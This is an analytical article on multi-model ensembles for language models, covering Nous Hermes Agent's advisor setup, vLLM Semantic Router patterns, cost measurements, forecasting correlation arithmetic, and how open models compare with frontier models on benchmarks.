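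Adding more models to a panel doesn't always help. In May, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 changed the average score from 66.0 to 65.9. Scores rose 2.4 points on academic questions and fell 2.7 on general knowledge, though both changes may be noise because each area had so few tasks. In June, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to a panel with Opus 4.8 raised the average by 0.7 points.

### One model acts, the others advise

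An ensemble can merge two research reports but usually not two half-finished repairs to a program. An agent's actions also change the files or web pages it works with, so several models acting at once would interfere with each other. Products for agent tasks mostly solve this by letting one model act while the others advise it.

Nous Research, which develops open models, built this into its agent software, Hermes Agent. According to the software's documentation, *Mixture of Agents*, the user picks a preset, a named combination of models. The advisers read the conversation between user and assistant but have no tools and don't see earlier tool calls. The software adds their advice to the prompt of the acting model, which makes the tool calls and writes the reply.

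Nous reports the following scores on HermesBench, its own benchmark.

| System | HermesBench |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, advised by GPT-5.5 | 0.8202 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 0.7607 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.7412 |

The gain over Opus is six points, or 7.8% of its score. Both models are closed, so the result is not direct evidence about open ensembles. Morishige quotes Teknium, who works on Hermes at Nous, as saying that he wants to reach Opus-level performance with combinations of open models, but the documentation reports no score for such a combination.

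Nous concludes that the second model's perspective raised the score. That may be right, but Nous doesn't report a control in which Opus is advised by another copy of Opus. OpenRouter found that pairing Opus with itself gained 6.7 points on DRACO, so self-pairing might also account for much of the six-point gain on HermesBench. HermesBench was still private when Morishige wrote, so outsiders couldn't run the control.

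The score may also not reflect how the current software performs. Until July 2026, the advisers commented again after every tool call. Since then, they have by default commented only once, at the start of each user request, because Nous had no benchmark results to justify the more expensive schedule. Morishige quoted the 0.8202 score before that change, so it probably comes from the older schedule. Users who keep the default settings may get a smaller gain.

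### Eighty times the price, or twice?

Morishige, an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod, timed the Hermes presets on two short prompts. One asked for an 80-character summary of MoA, and the other asked for a fair way to share three apples and four oranges. With the default preset, which adds DeepSeek V4 Pro as a second adviser, the summary took 40.6 seconds, compared with 6.8 for Opus alone. The fruit question took 9.3 seconds with the preset and 7.1 with Opus alone.

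He then built a preset with three advisers and read the charges from his OpenRouter account. Each ensemble answer cost about $0.24, and he estimated $0.003 for an answer from Opus alone, which gives his figure of 80 times.

The 80-fold figure greatly overstates the cost of the ensemble itself. Morishige called Opus directly, with almost nothing in the prompt except his question, while Hermes sends long instructions and tool descriptions with every request. He acknowledges that this makes the baseline extreme. A single model inside Hermes read about 24,400 tokens for the summary prompt, which would cost about $0.12 at the price he gives for Opus, $5 per million input tokens. The ensemble costs twice that, so most of the 80-fold difference comes from running an agent, with or without an ensemble.

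Paying twice as much for a 7.8% higher score could be reasonable on a difficult job, but neither of Morishige's prompts was difficult, and his test doesn't measure quality. In his last experiment, each system used a program to calculate 17 × 23. All of them got 391, but the ensembles took over four times as long as Opus.

### Deciding when an ensemble is worth running

vLLM is open-source software for running language models on one's own hardware. Its Semantic Router project sits in front of a collection of models and decides how to handle each prompt, so it can combine a router with an ensemble. vLLM's *Micro-Agent* (2026) describes five patterns that the router can choose from:

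- Confidence is a cascade. The score that decides whether to move on to another model can come from the probabilities the first model assigned to its own words, or from a separate check of the answer.
- Ratings runs several models at once, up to a fixed limit, and weights their answers by ratings of the models.
- ReMoM collects several attempts at a problem, waits until enough have succeeded, and has a fuser merge them into the required format. If the fuser fails, the router can return the best valid attempt.
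- Fusion uses a panel, a critic and a fuser, much like OpenRouter's service.
- Workflows gives models different roles, either fixed in advance or assigned by a planner.

An operator might send simple prompts to one fast model and reserve Fusion for difficult research. Unlike OpenRouter's hosted service, this version can run the panel entirely on private machines. However, only the fuser can call tools, so panel members can't each search the web as OpenRouter's do. The gains on DRACO may depend partly on those separate searches.

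vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026), the post that introduced Fusion, cites OpenRouter's DRACO scores as a reason to build it, and says plainly that they are not vLLM's results. It leaves the comparison of Fusion with single models to a later public evaluation. So in mid-June the case for this open-source version rested on a competitor's closed fuser.

A month later, vLLM's *Beyond a Single Model* (2026) set a stricter standard than OpenRouter or Nous had applied. It argues that a combination should have to beat the best fixed model with the same amount of active compute, since otherwise the gain may only be "brute-force scaling behind a clever graph". It also asks developers to publish cases where combining models doesn't help. This standard is close to the rule PACE proposes for academic comparisons. Neither OpenRouter's headline nor the HermesBench score meets it.

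### Research answers, forecasts and small teams

Independent results are more mixed than the sellers' figures. In Wu and colleagues' study, the fused research answers scored about the same as the best single candidate, even with a written analysis before the final answer. OpenRouter's panels, however, beat their best members by several points. The choice of fuser probably explains part of the difference. Wu and colleagues used Grok 4.6, which was much weaker alone than the best candidate, while OpenRouter used Opus 4.8, which was close to the best member of most of its panels.

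Forecasting suits ensembles less well. A forecast is a single number, so a fuser can't improve it by adding a useful point from another draft, and different models' errors are strongly correlated. Some arithmetic shows how little better one model has to be before averaging stops paying. Suppose two of three models have errors with variance 1, the best model's errors have variance v, all errors average zero, and every pair has correlation r. The average of the three forecasts then has error variance

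( v + 2 + 2r · (2√v + 1) ) / 9

The best model does better alone when v is smaller than this. With r = 0.77, the figure from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, that happens once v falls below about 0.78, meaning the model's squared error is about 22% lower than its two partners'. With r = 0.2, a typical value for human forecasters, v would have to fall below 0.36, so averaging three people is sensible unless one of them is far better than the others. An average of three language models stops helping at a much smaller lead, unless it gives the best model extra weight.

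There is some encouraging evidence about small models on agent tasks. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* compares small multi-agent teams with large single agents on tasks in the style of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, and reports a consistent advantage for the small teams. But in each team an organiser divides the job among specialised helpers, which exchange only limited messages. No two models answer the same prompt, so there is nothing to rank or fuse, and the result doesn't show that a panel would do equally well. On machine-learning competitions, where five small models all worked on the same program, *Diversity over Scale* found that the group had no significant lead over its best member.

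### How far behind are the best open models?

OpenRouter, TrustedRouter and Nous compared their ensembles with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the leading single models of June 2026. By November the leading models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and no one appears to have published a test of an ensemble of open models against any of them. It is therefore unclear whether a panel that matched Fable 5 in June would come close to Fable 5.2.

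Open models have improved too, and how far they trail depends heavily on the task. On the security benchmark described earlier, the open GLM-5.3-flash scored higher than Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. In August, the web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026) published results for 12 models on programming tasks, with 63 runs per model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 92% of its runs. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, the successor to the open Kimi K2.6, each succeeded in 90%, one run fewer. GLM 5.3 succeeded in 50 of its 63 runs, as many as Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the final answers for OpenRouter's cheap panel. If K3's weights are open like its predecessor's, one open model was already level with the best models of that summer on this kind of work, and an ensemble had almost nothing left to gain.

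The gap is much wider on long professional jobs. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on tasks from particular occupations, and its tax section includes newer models. Kimi K3 scored 13.4% on that section and DeepSeek V4 Pro 6.9%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, scored 18.3% and GPT-6 Sol 17.1%. An ensemble built around Kimi K3 would have to beat Kimi K3's own score by more than a third to match Gemini 3.8 Flash. In OpenRouter's June test, the cheap panel improved on its best member by 7%, with a closed frontier model writing the answers.
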